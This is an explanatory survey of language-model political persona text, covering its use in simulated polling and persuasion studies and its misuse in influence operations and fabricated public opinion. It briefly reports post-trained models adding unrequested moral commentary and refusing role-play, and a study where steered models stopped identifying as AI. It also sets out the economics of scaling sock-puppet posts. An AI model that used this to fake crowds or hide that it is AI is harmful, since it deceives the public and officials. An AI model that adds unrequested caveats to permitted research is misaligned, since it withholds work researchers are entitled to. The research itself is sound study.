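# Political persona text written by language models: its use in persuasion and survey research, and its misuse

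## What persona text is and how a language model produces it

Political persona text is first-person writing that a language model produces in the voice of a particular kind of person, such as a committed conservative, a climate campaigner or a member of an ethnic or religious group. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. A user gives the model a persona prompt, which describes someone's age, party, religion or life story, and then a question or a task. Social scientists use the output to simulate survey respondents and to study persuasion. Covert political campaigns use it to invent supporters, and it can pass for real public opinion in polls and government consultations.

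Take an invented case. The persona prompt describes a 58-year-old woman who lives outside a small town, heats with propane and votes in most elections. The task is to give her view of a proposed rule that would phase out new gas appliances. A model might write:

> We're eleven miles from town and the power went out four times last winter. When that happens, we cook on the propane stove, and the propane heater keeps the pipes from freezing. I'm not against cleaner air. But nobody who wrote this rule has asked what a new electric range and the wiring for it would cost on our road, or what we're supposed to do in January when the line is down.

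The woman is fictional, and the paragraph is not evidence that anyone holds her view. It doesn't express the model's own opinion either. A prompt describing a nurse with an asthmatic son would produce an equally fluent paragraph in favour of the rule. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model has no beliefs of its own and that even a chatbot's usual helpful manner is a role. On that view, a researcher who asks a model about gas appliances without a persona prompt learns how its default character answers, which is useful to know but separate from persona text.

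Impersonation differs because it attributes words to a real, named person, who can deny having said them. Ordinary political copywriting makes no claim about who is speaking. A reader can weigh the argument that "the rule would cost rural households money" without caring who wrote it. The propane paragraph, by contrast, persuades partly through an invented account of living through a winter. Partisan role-play is close to copywriting. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models ...* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines it as adopting the language and beliefs of a political party without openly naming the party.

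### How a persona prompt changes the output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(next token | all tokens so far). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

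A language model predicts what plausibly follows in a document, which may not be what the user wants. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the input "What is 15 times 37?" A person expects 555, but a model trained only to predict text could just as plausibly continue with another arithmetic question, because the sentence could come from an exam paper.

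A persona prompt works through this same step. It adds tokens to the text so far, which changes the probabilities of everything after it. For example, using made-up numbers, a model without any description might give the word "another" a probability of 1 in 100 after the words "This rule is". With the rural description in front, "another", as in "another idea from people who have never lived out here", might rise to 8 in 100. Once the software draws that word, it becomes part of the text and makes the next word more likely to continue the complaint. These small shifts add up over the paragraph, so that it sounds like a recognisable speaker.

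A short description can carry so much information because of how the model is trained. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model to predict how documents continue. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a web forum well requires modelling the people who post there, with their goals, writing styles and dispositions. The model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas, as a by-product. Anthropic's shorter account, *The persona selection model*, compares personas to Hamlet, whose motives can be sensibly discussed although he is not real. It also distinguishes a persona from the computer system that generates it.

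The character is also less settled than a role in a scripted play. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object has not chosen one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Likewise, the prompt fixes the age and heating of the woman outside town, but her church, her children and her opinion of the governor remain open until the draws settle them. A hundred runs of the prompt produce a hundred somewhat different women. Survey researchers and people who want to fake a crowd both need this variety.

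### What post-training changes

Pre-training produces a base model. Most people only use models that have also been through post-training, which changes how a model behaves, mainly by reinforcing helpful and accurate answers in sample conversations. Developers often do this with a reward model, a second model that scores text. In persuasion research, a reward model may instead score how much a message is likely to change opinions. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one character, the "Assistant", and the model can still simulate other characters. They consider this picture useful but are unsure how complete it is.

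In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three openly available models represent characters internally. They had each model play 275 roles, generated 1,200 responses per role, and averaged the internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes. The roles differed most along a range from Assistant-like characters, such as reviewers and consultants, to bards, ghosts and tricksters, with the default Assistant near the first end. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that end, the models took on assigned roles more fully and more often stopped identifying themselves as AI. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. The roles were character types such as *editor*, *jester* and *zealot*, so the finding applies to political personas only by extension, but it fits the everyday observation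 that a one-paragraph description is enough to change the character a model writes as.

Post-training affects the persona text a model writes. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic opinion from a Pew Research Center survey. In one task the models answered in free text as individual members of a group, such as Republicans or Protestants, and the researchers tallied the answers. The base models came closer to the real distribution in every comparison. Measured by shared word pairs, the post-trained models' answers resembled one another 8 to 14 times as much as the base models' answers did. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size. In the other task the models estimated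 directly what share of a group would choose each option, and the post-trained versions generally did better. A post-trained model can therefore estimate fairly well how rural voters divide on a question, yet give very similar answers each time it writes as one of them.

The comparison covers only small and medium-sized models and one survey from 2019. Outside researchers cannot repeat it on the leading models because developers do not release the base versions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, provides similar evidence. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training improved the simulation on questions where people mostly agree and worsened it where they are most divided. Political persona text is usually about divisive questions.

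Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a much larger dataset, with records of psychological experiments on 208,021 people. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than post-trained ones did in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of one model family. The researchers also put each participant's details, such as age, nationality and education, before the record, as a persona prompt would, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses. Many of these experiments have little to do with politics (in one, people judged whether a string of letters is an English word), so such details might still help models predict political opinions.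 Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about the "digital twin", a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person, because a prompt can make text more typical of a group without accurately representing any particular member.

### One paragraph, four uses

People could use the propane paragraph in at least four ways. A researcher could ask the model the question about the rule and record the paragraph as the answer of a synthetic respondent, which is a model that answers survey questions in the role of a described person. A campaign against the rule could print it in a leaflet beside a photograph of a farmhouse. Someone could post it on a town's online forum from an account with a woman's name, or submit it to the agency drafting the rule, where an official would read it as a comment from a resident.

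The wording is the same in each case, but the researcher knows that the text is synthetic, while the neighbours on the forum and the official at the agency do not and will draw conclusions from it about what people nearby think. Disclosure can also determine whether a use is deceptive. A pollster who publishes simulated answers as interviews deceives the public, but a leaflet that labels its farmhouse resident as an invented illustration does not. The wording alone does not show whether a use is deceptive. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets rules for customers of the company's Claude models, also distinguishes uses by whether they mislead people. It forbids fake personas that mislead people about a text's origin, about "how widely a view is held" or about whether they are dealing with a human, and it exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

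Persona text has three main legitimate uses. The first is simulating respondents. This includes silicon sampling, in which researchers match a set of synthetic respondents to a population's make-up and use the answers to estimate its opinions. The method's value depends on algorithmic fidelity, which is how well a model reproduces the link between people's backgrounds and their opinions. Second, researchers use persona text as material in persuasion experiments. Third, they use persona prompts to test models themselves, as Lu and colleagues did with their 275 roles.

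The two main misuses are influence operations and fabricated opinion. Goldstein and colleagues define an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions, whether or not the message is true. These operations typically use sock puppets, which are fake accounts presented as independent people, and astroturfing, which makes an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. Fabricated opinion misrepresents the public's existing views to those trying to learn them, such as an agency collecting comments or a pollster running an opt-in survey, whose respondents sign themselves up online instead of being drawn at random. A forum full of sock puppets can both influence people's views and misrepresent them.

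### The Internet Research Agency and the forecasts of 2021 to 2023

Invented political speakers are older than language models. The best-known recent examples came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. The US Senate Intelligence Committee described the agency as Kremlin-backed and as working to sow discord and influence the 2016 US presidential election (*Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media*, 2019). The agency's staff ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and wrote directly to members of both groups. Other accounts posed as liberal voters and discouraged real liberals from supporting Hillary Clinton.

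How much this achieved is uncertain. In 2016 the agency organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have happened without it. But Christopher Bail and colleagues found that interacting with the agency's accounts in late 2017 had no substantial effect on the political attitudes of American Twitter users. The work was also laborious and left traces. Investigators could spot fake Americans by their misused idioms, and networks of automated accounts by their identical posts.

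In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a model that could write passable news stories. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 report by Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model excelled at writing many short messages on one theme with little human help. Within minutes, a person working with the model produced credible messages aimed at members of particular groups, although the model fell back on stereotypes and racist language. The researchers expected people to stay involved and held that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, as Axios reported in *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021). They called automated deception a plausible future, "not inevitability", and regarded their results as a low estimate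 of what such systems could do.

Goldstein and colleagues put the economic case into a formula. Suppose a writer earns *w* an hour and writes *H* posts in that time, so that each post costs *w/H*. With a model, the machine cost per post is *c*, a reviewer on the same wage checks *R* posts an hour, and a share *p* of them is usable. Each usable post then costs (*c* + *w/R*)/*p*. If *c* is close to nothing, the model is the cheaper option whenever

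*R/H* > 1/*p*.

If one in five of a model's posts is usable, using the model saves money as long as a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. In an invented example, a worker earns $15 an hour and can either write ten posts or review a hundred in that time. A hand-written post then costs $1.50, and a usable machine-written one costs 75 cents. A better model that raised the usable share from 20 to 80 per cent would cut the machine-written cost to about 19 cents, even with wages and reading speed unchanged. Goldstein and colleagues also expected that operations would become harder to discover, because a model can word the same message differently every time.

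The formula covers only writing. An operation also needs accounts and readers, which is why CSET recommended that defenders concentrate on fake accounts and other infrastructure rather than on identifying who or what wrote a text. The first reports from a developer supported this. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations that had used the company's models to write comments and articles and, in some cases, to make up names and biographies for accounts. None rated higher than 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale of how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. A 2 means activity on several platforms with no uptake in genuine communities. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught in a three-month period, so it provides little evidence about any that went undetected.

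### How experiments measure persuasion

A text can reach many people without changing their minds. Even if people who read the propane paragraph on a forum oppose the appliance rule more than other people do, that is little evidence that the paragraph persuaded them, since people who visit a forum about propane prices probably opposed the rule beforehand.

An experiment deals with this by randomisation, which means letting chance decide who reads the paragraph. Those who do not read it form the control group and answer the same questions. Because the division is random, the two groups are alike on average in party, age, income and everything nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would readily produce, the message caused the difference. Chance alone tends to leave smaller differences between larger groups.

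The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude between the two groups, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers commonly count movement toward the message's position as positive, whichever side the message takes. If support for the rule averages 52 in the control group and 47 among readers of the paragraph, the effect is 5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with 4,955 Americans, who each read a randomly chosen message on each of three disputed issues. Some messages came from GPT-4 in the role of a partisan, some from GPT-4 without a role, and some from professional political consultants. The extra groups matter because a comparison with the control group shows only whether a message persuades. Testing whether the persona contributes anything requires comparing the persona message with a plain argument for the same position. If both move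 readers by 5 points, the persona added nothing. An average of 5 points may mean that many readers shifted slightly or that a few shifted a great deal, and it measures answers on a scale rather than votes.

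## Analyses of the text: what models write when given a political identity

Researchers can study persona text itself before testing it on readers or comparing it with survey data. They collect a few hundred answers to the same persona prompt and look at what the answers share, which words they overuse, and what changes with the topic or the model. This is inexpensive and reveals patterns that multiple-choice answers hide, but it cannot show whether the text is accurate about real people or whether it affects readers. For example, if ninety of a hundred simulated rural voters mention the weather, that shows what the model tends to write, and real rural voters may or may not mention it as often.

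### Caricature

People often complain that persona text exaggerates the persona. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a definition of caricature that a computer can apply. Text is a caricature if it exaggerates what sets a group apart and neglects the topic under discussion. GPT-4 stayed on topic when it commented on computers and electronics as "a person", but wrote about identity and LGBTQ+ activism when it commented as a nonbinary person.

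Measuring this takes three batches of 100 texts. Suppose the persona is a conservative and the topic is health. In one batch a conservative comments on health, in another "a person" comments on health, and in the last a conservative comments with no topic given. A classifier first tries to tell the conservative's health comments from the person's. If it can only guess, there is no caricature. If it succeeds, the difference may still be legitimate, since conservatives and other people do disagree about health policy. The researchers therefore also find the words that best separate the conservative without a topic from the person discussing health, and use them to define a scale running from "about health" to "about being conservative". Let *t* be the average position of the person's comments on this scale, *p* that of the conservative without a topic, and *b* that of the conservative on health.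 Then

exaggeration = (*b* − *t*)/(*p* − *t*).

At 0, the conservative's comments on health read like anyone's. At 1, they read as if the prompt had never mentioned health.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to 15 personas, in forum posts on a range of subjects and in interview answers to contentious survey questions. The classifier identified every persona at better than chance. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and lowest for "man" and "woman". Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health or relationships produced the most caricature, and specific questions produced much less, probably because a broad topic gives the model few details to use, so it relies mostly on the identity label. This suggests that the propane paragraph, which answers a question about one rule, is less at risk of caricature than a post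 by the same woman about "energy".

The caricature score compares GPT-4's output only with other GPT-4 output, so it can miss a stereotype that appears in everything the model writes for a persona. The simulated women scored low on caricature, but when one of them was given no topic, she wrote about how satisfied she was with her new vacuum cleaner.

Comparisons of model text with real posts have produced mixed results. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared partisan replies written by models with human tweets. The models overused emojis, especially those linked to stereotypical political identities, and one model, Mistral, put emojis and hashtags in over 49 per cent of its replies. *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), which simulated Reddit comments from the 2016 US election, found only slight shifts in how strongly users backed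 or opposed their candidate, and no strong or systematic partisan bias. These findings are compatible, because a simulated comment can support Trump about as firmly as a real one and still contain far more hashtags.

### Flattening and the outsider's view

Persona text can also be too uniform, which researchers call flattening. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested for flattening and for misportrayal, where the text sounds more like an outsider's idea of a group than like its members. They gathered free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered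 in the same roles, 100 times each.

Misportrayal was common but uneven. The researchers used six measures of similarity on each model. When models were asked what it is like to be a member of the group, their answers as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of 24 comparisons. The count was 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person. On political questions, the White persona did better, with a count of 15 out of 48, compared with 27 each for the personas with impaired vision and from Generation Z, and 32 for the nonbinary persona, the highest count. Giving its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is how a sighted person might suppose that blindness affects someone's politics.

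Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since text on the web seldom states its author's identity. A phrase such as "a blind person" is at least as likely to come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind writer, so a prompt that uses the label draws on outsiders' writing. In an experiment that supports this explanation, replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a typical name, such as Darnell Pierre, usually moved the answers closer to what Black participants had written, though not all the way.

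Flattening was more consistent, with all four models giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. The two GPT models typically covered only three of five answer categories in 100 responses. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the human ones.

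Post-training is a more likely cause of the similarity between answers than pre-training, which Wang and colleagues blame. All four models in their study had some form of post-training, and in Grief-Albert and colleagues' comparison it made answers far more alike. Wang and colleagues' explanation, that pre-training rewards a model for producing the likeliest text, is doubtful because a model trained to predict text scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, including the rare ones.

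The models in that study are old, but newer work finds similar problems. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* compared five open models with 193 people on stereotypes about 50 combined identities, and again found systematic mismatches. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the objection that a prompt like "You are a Republican" gives the model too little information to tell one Republican from another. Adding information about individuals' behaviour made the answers more varied, but they still varied less than people's.

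*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models and found that their free text kept a persona's gender and country but lost age and social class. The propane paragraph could easily fail to show that its speaker is 58. The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated differences in personal traits far beyond those found in people. In one family of models, larger models did no better. The study included no leading commercial models, so the strongest current ones may do better.

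An identity label can also shift a persona's politics when the prompt doesn't specify any. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), Gemini-2.5-flash moved left by 0.38 on an economic scale when it answered as a non-binary person. But it also moved left by 0.30 as a man and 0.22 as a woman, so much of the shift seems to come from having a persona at all. Llama-3.3 did not move as a man and moved by only 0.08 as a woman or a non-binary person.

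### Life stories written by the model

If short descriptions produce stereotypes, one remedy is to have a model fill in the rest of each person's life. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, examined how this affects simulated votes and opinions. The simplest personas contained only age, sex, race and state, sampled from US census data without using a model. In a second version, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed lists. In a third, it also made up less standardised details, such as political affiliation and hobbies. In the fullest version, it wrote a free-form life story around the census details. The researchers generated about a million personas with six open models, then had models vote and answer questions as these people.

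In the simulated 2024 presidential election, personas built only from census data came closest to the real result. The more of a persona the model had written, the further the vote shifted towards the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote full life stories for the personas and cast their votes, the Democratic candidate won every state. The simulations of 2016 and 2020 shifted the same way, even though the training data presumably included those results. The shift also persisted when one model wrote the personas and another cast the votes.

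As the personas gained model-written detail, their other opinions shifted too. They increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one without green features, humanities degrees to science and engineering degrees, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers to compare these with, so their results don't show which level of detail best matches the public. But a carmaker or climate campaign surveying such personas would get greener answers if it asked the model for longer biographies.

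The life stories hint at the cause. Their tone grew more positive as the model wrote more. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were frequent, and signs of hardship were largely missing. A model asked to write a life story for a 58-year-old woman in a rural county might make her a retired teacher who is proud of her garden and volunteers at the library. A thousand biographies written this way will include too few people who are behind on their heating bills.

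Cheerfulness may not fully explain the leftward drift, because in the third version the model also chose each person's political affiliation, which could shift the vote directly. Li and colleagues' analysis of tone does not separate these two effects. They also found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned substantially to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election, so researchers cannot correct for the drift by moving every model's results to the right by a fixed amount.

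### What post-training removes

Models distort life stories by adding material, and post-training also affects what they will leave out. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models. Each model spoke as a member of a group, such as a Republican, a Muslim or a gay person, who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group of the same type, and then gave an opinion of the second group. GPT-4o coded the 5,400 answers and agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another.

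Given the same prompts as the base models, the post-trained models often stepped out of the role. About 40 per cent of their answers contained moral commentary, compared with about 1 per cent of the base models' answers. One model praised the persona for respecting people of Asian descent and then warned against generalising about them. Many answers were also written in the voice of an AI assistant. Instructing the models to leave out such remarks made the remarks less common but outright refusals more common.

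Even with that instruction, the post-trained models' answers matched the attitude in the prompt only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent for the base models. A third of the prompts called for dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, but only 9 per cent of the post-trained models' were. Someone using a post-trained model to study prejudice would therefore find too little of it, because developers had trained the model to be harmless.

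Political party was an exception. Post-training made almost no difference to whether a model with a Republican, Democratic or independent persona gave an opinion or matched the prompt. Some of the largest differences came from personas defined only by a favourite colour. On cargo shorts, which the researchers used as a neutral topic, the post-trained models did slightly better than the base models. Post-training therefore does not always make models worse at playing roles, and its effect on one kind of identity does not reliably predict its effect on another. When Lyman and colleagues compared model answers with human answers on a different task, post-training improved some aspects of the match and worsened others.

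### Personas in an argument

The text in these studies mostly answers a single question, whereas a persona on a forum has to respond to people who disagree. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested this with eight personas ranging from far left to far right, each with a set style and tone. Four models small enough to run on consumer hardware wrote replies to 180 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each reply addressed either the original post or the comment that the poster had picked as the best answer. A language model then scored all 11,520 replies.

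The choice of model explained only about 5 per cent or less of the variation in how well replies fitted the persona and its ideology. The design of the persona mattered more. When the judge could see the conversation as well as the reply, the score for an empathetic, motivational moderate rose by up to 0.47 on a five-point scale, while the score for a right-wing persona meant to be both empathetic and sarcastic fell by up to 0.59. Olejnik concludes that restricting access to particular models would do little to prevent this kind of text. None of the replies was a refusal, in contrast to Lyman and colleagues' results, perhaps because models are less likely to refuse to argue about an issue than to disparage an ethnic group.

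Replying to a counter-argument made the text more extreme. Depending on the model, the judge rated 42 to 64 per cent of the far-left and far-right personas' direct replies as extreme, compared with 69 to 85 per cent of their replies to a counter-argument. People may also become more strident when someone contradicts them, but the study has no human replies for comparison.

No human rated the text either, and the judge was one of the four models that had written it. The scoring also favours strong language, because rhetorical intensity makes up 30 per cent of the ideology score, so moderate personas lose points for moderate language. This weakens Olejnik's suggestion that extreme voices are easier to automate than moderate ones. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) checked personas against real votes, and models did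 worst on the groups at the political edges, so a model can evidently imitate far-right language and still predict far-right votes poorly.

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes an earlier test in which seven models, given invented biographies, responded more strongly to right-authoritarian cues than to left-libertarian ones. Many models lean left by default, so they may have further to move to the right. In the same test, larger models covered a wider range of positions.

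### Tests that models write for other models

Researchers also use persona text to examine the models themselves. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had language models write first-person statements of political views, personality traits and other attitudes, then asked models whether they agreed. An invented example is "I believe the government should stop people installing gas boilers." Models can produce far more of these items than researchers could write by hand. But the items are persona text too, so a test for conservatism may partly measure agreement with a model's caricature of a conservative.

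Perez and colleagues also found that models tend to give the answer a user seems to want, which is called sycophancy. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with playing a persona, because both can change the politics of an answer. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, separates the two by changing who holds the identity. In one condition, the prompt tells the model that it is an environmental campaigner, a chief financial officer or one of nine other characters. In another, the user claims the same identity. A greener answer is what the researcher asked for when the model has been given the identity, but it suggests that the model is adapting to the user when the user claims it.

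The wording of a test can have a similar effect. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change of terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open models and 4.2 per cent for closed commercial models.

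*Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) shows that even how prompts are built can produce an apparent political leaning. Many tests insert a topic into a fixed sentence, such as "What is your opinion on [topic]?" Chalkidis compared 2,700 prompts of this kind with 2,700 that a model wrote in full, using real users' questions as examples. Both sets covered climate change, immigration, AI and three international conflicts, and both included prompts meant to be neutral. Three human annotators found the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less so.

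The difference was largest on climate change and the war in Ukraine. On a scale from −2 to +2, where negative scores indicate support for urgent climate action, GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.63 with neutral templated prompts for information about climate change and −0.39 with the model-written prompts. The templates inserted the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that a response is needed. Across all the neutral conditions, answers were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint with templated prompts and 0.07 points with model-written prompts.

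Chalkidis concludes that templates exaggerate a model's leanings. The loaded phrase makes that convincing for climate change, but the lower figure may not be accurate either. A model asked to write an even-handed question may write a blander one than people would, and so get a blander answer. The study covers only two models, and it has no independent measure of their politics to check either set of prompts against.

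## Comparisons of synthetic respondents with real surveys

Researchers test synthetic respondents by asking them and real people the same questions and comparing the answers. Most tests compare both the topline (the result for the whole population) and subgroups such as Republicans or people over 65. The topline can look accurate even when the subgroups are wrong, because too much support in one group can cancel out too little in another.

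Low response rates give pollsters a practical reason to be interested in synthetic respondents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that only about 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. Morris, Leff and Enns wrote it for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and could lose business if synthetic respondents worked well. The Pew Research Center, which ran another large test in 2026, also depends on human surveys. Companies that sell simulated respondents could gain business if the method worked well.

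### From a population table to an estimate

Silicon sampling starts with a table of the population. Suppose 30 per cent of a state's adults live in rural areas and 70 per cent in towns and cities. A researcher draws 1,000 profiles at random from the census, each with an age, sex, education, income and place of residence, and turns each into a persona prompt. The model then answers the question about phasing out new gas appliances once for every persona.

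By chance, the draw may include 280 rural personas instead of 300. The researcher corrects for this by weighting, which means counting each rural answer slightly more and each urban answer slightly less. If 30 per cent of the rural personas and 60 per cent of the urban ones support the rule, the estimate is

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 51 per cent.

Pollsters weight real interviews in the same way. Weighting corrects the share of rural personas but not the answers the model gives for them. If 40 per cent of real rural adults support the rule, this estimate is 3 points too low, however closely the sample matches the census.

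Some researchers base each synthetic respondent's profile on a person who took a real survey, so they can compare the two sets of answers. Others build profiles from population tables, such as those from a census, which also works where no survey exists. But a census doesn't record party or ideology, which predict political answers better than age or income do.

Morris and colleagues dealt with this in a system they call THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and added facts about each person's local area, such as its median income and 2020 presidential vote. They then trained statistical models on about 15,000 of Verasight's interviews and used the models to impute, or fill in, each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of its own finances and main source of news.

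GPT-5.4 received each profile as a record of a background interview. For each of 16 questions, it gave a probability for every option rather than choosing one, such as a 65 per cent chance that the person approves of President Trump, a 30 per cent chance of disapproval and a 5 per cent chance of "don't know". The researchers weighted the personas to match the census and the political make-up of Verasight's surveys, then averaged the probabilities. The method therefore still needed many human interviews. Morris and colleagues put the cost of 15,000 interviews at $65,000 to $70,000.

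### Algorithmic fidelity and its first critics

The method goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term algorithmic fidelity and set four criteria for it. The first is a "social science Turing test", which a model passes if readers cannot tell its answers from human ones. Backward continuity means a reader could work out the persona's main traits from the answer, as one could guess from the propane paragraph that its speaker lives in the country. Forward continuity means the answer follows naturally from the prompt in content and tone. Pattern correspondence means traits, opinions and behaviour go together as they do in human data. For example, churchgoing should predict views on abortion about as strongly among the personas as among real people.

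Pollsters depend mainly on pattern correspondence. Text that misrepresents a group can still meet the other criteria. For example, a caricature of a conservative would show more backward continuity than most real conservatives' writing, since few people reveal their politics in every sentence.

Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short first-person biographies based on participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, GPT-3's predictions matched the participants' reported votes nearly nine times in ten, but they were much less accurate for independents who leaned towards neither party. In another test, people read lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, some written by humans and some by GPT-3. They judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be written by humans.

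The biographies included party and ideology, which makes the match on votes less impressive. Guessing that Democrats vote for Democrats and Republicans for Republicans would also have been right most of the time. The weak results for independents suggest that GPT-3 added little where party did not predict the vote.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions with those of 60 groups in the US population. Without a persona, the models' opinions differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's, but most of the gap remained. One post-trained model gave President Biden an approval rating of over 99 per cent, an early example of a model presenting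 a common opinion as nearly unanimous.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) then showed that synthetic responses can have accurate averages and still contain serious errors. They gave ChatGPT personas based on participants in the same election studies and had it rate each persona's feelings towards political and social groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied much less than those of real participants. They also estimated regression coefficients, which show how much a rating changes, on average, with one trait when the other traits stay the same. About half of the coefficients from the synthetic data differed significantly from the human ones, and in about a third of those cases the sign was wrong, so an analyst might conclude that older people feel warmer towards a group when they feel colder.

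The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model in between. A pollster using synthetic respondents over those months could have mistaken the model change for a shift in public opinion.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Most recent tests report the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the synthetic and real percentages across the answer options, ignoring whether each synthetic figure is too high or too low. If 40 per cent of real people approve of a policy, 55 per cent disapprove and 5 per cent don't know, and the synthetic figures are 43, 50 and 7, the differences are 3, 5 and 2 points, and the mean absolute error is 3.3 points.

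Repeated surveys of real people differ from one another, so a synthetic poll should not be expected to match a real one exactly. Morris and colleagues estimated the unavoidable error by drawing 100 random samples of 1,000 people from Verasight's interviews and measuring how far each sample's results were from the full results. A synthetic poll with no more error than this is as accurate as another human poll of 1,000 people would be, provided that Verasight's interviews are themselves accurate.

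*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) reports Verasight's first test, which used GPT-4o-mini and simple descriptions of 1,500 real respondents. The model's overall estimate of Trump's approval was off by about four points. But it misclassified about 20 per cent of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him, and its figures for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average. On the less familiar question of whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built, its answers put the wrong side ahead and included almost no "don't know" responses.

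More detailed descriptions of respondents did not reliably improve the estimates. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight used GPT-5, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariffs. Estimates of congressional vote intention improved, but those of Trump's approval got worse, and those on immigration stayed far from the real figures in every version. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) extended the tests to subjects such as health care, education and technology. Over 52 questions, GPT-5.2's estimates were off by an average of 14.5 points per answer option. That average excludes questions that allowed several answers, because the model did so badly on them that the researchers set the results aside.

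THESEUS did better, with a mean absolute error of 6.6 points across its 16 questions. Its error was 1.8 points on congressional vote intention and 2.1 on Trump's approval, close to what another human poll would achieve. Its largest error, 12.8 points, was on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela in January 2026. Morris and colleagues attribute this pattern to party identity. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 per cent of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote intention, but they are weak predictors of how closely someone follows foreign news.

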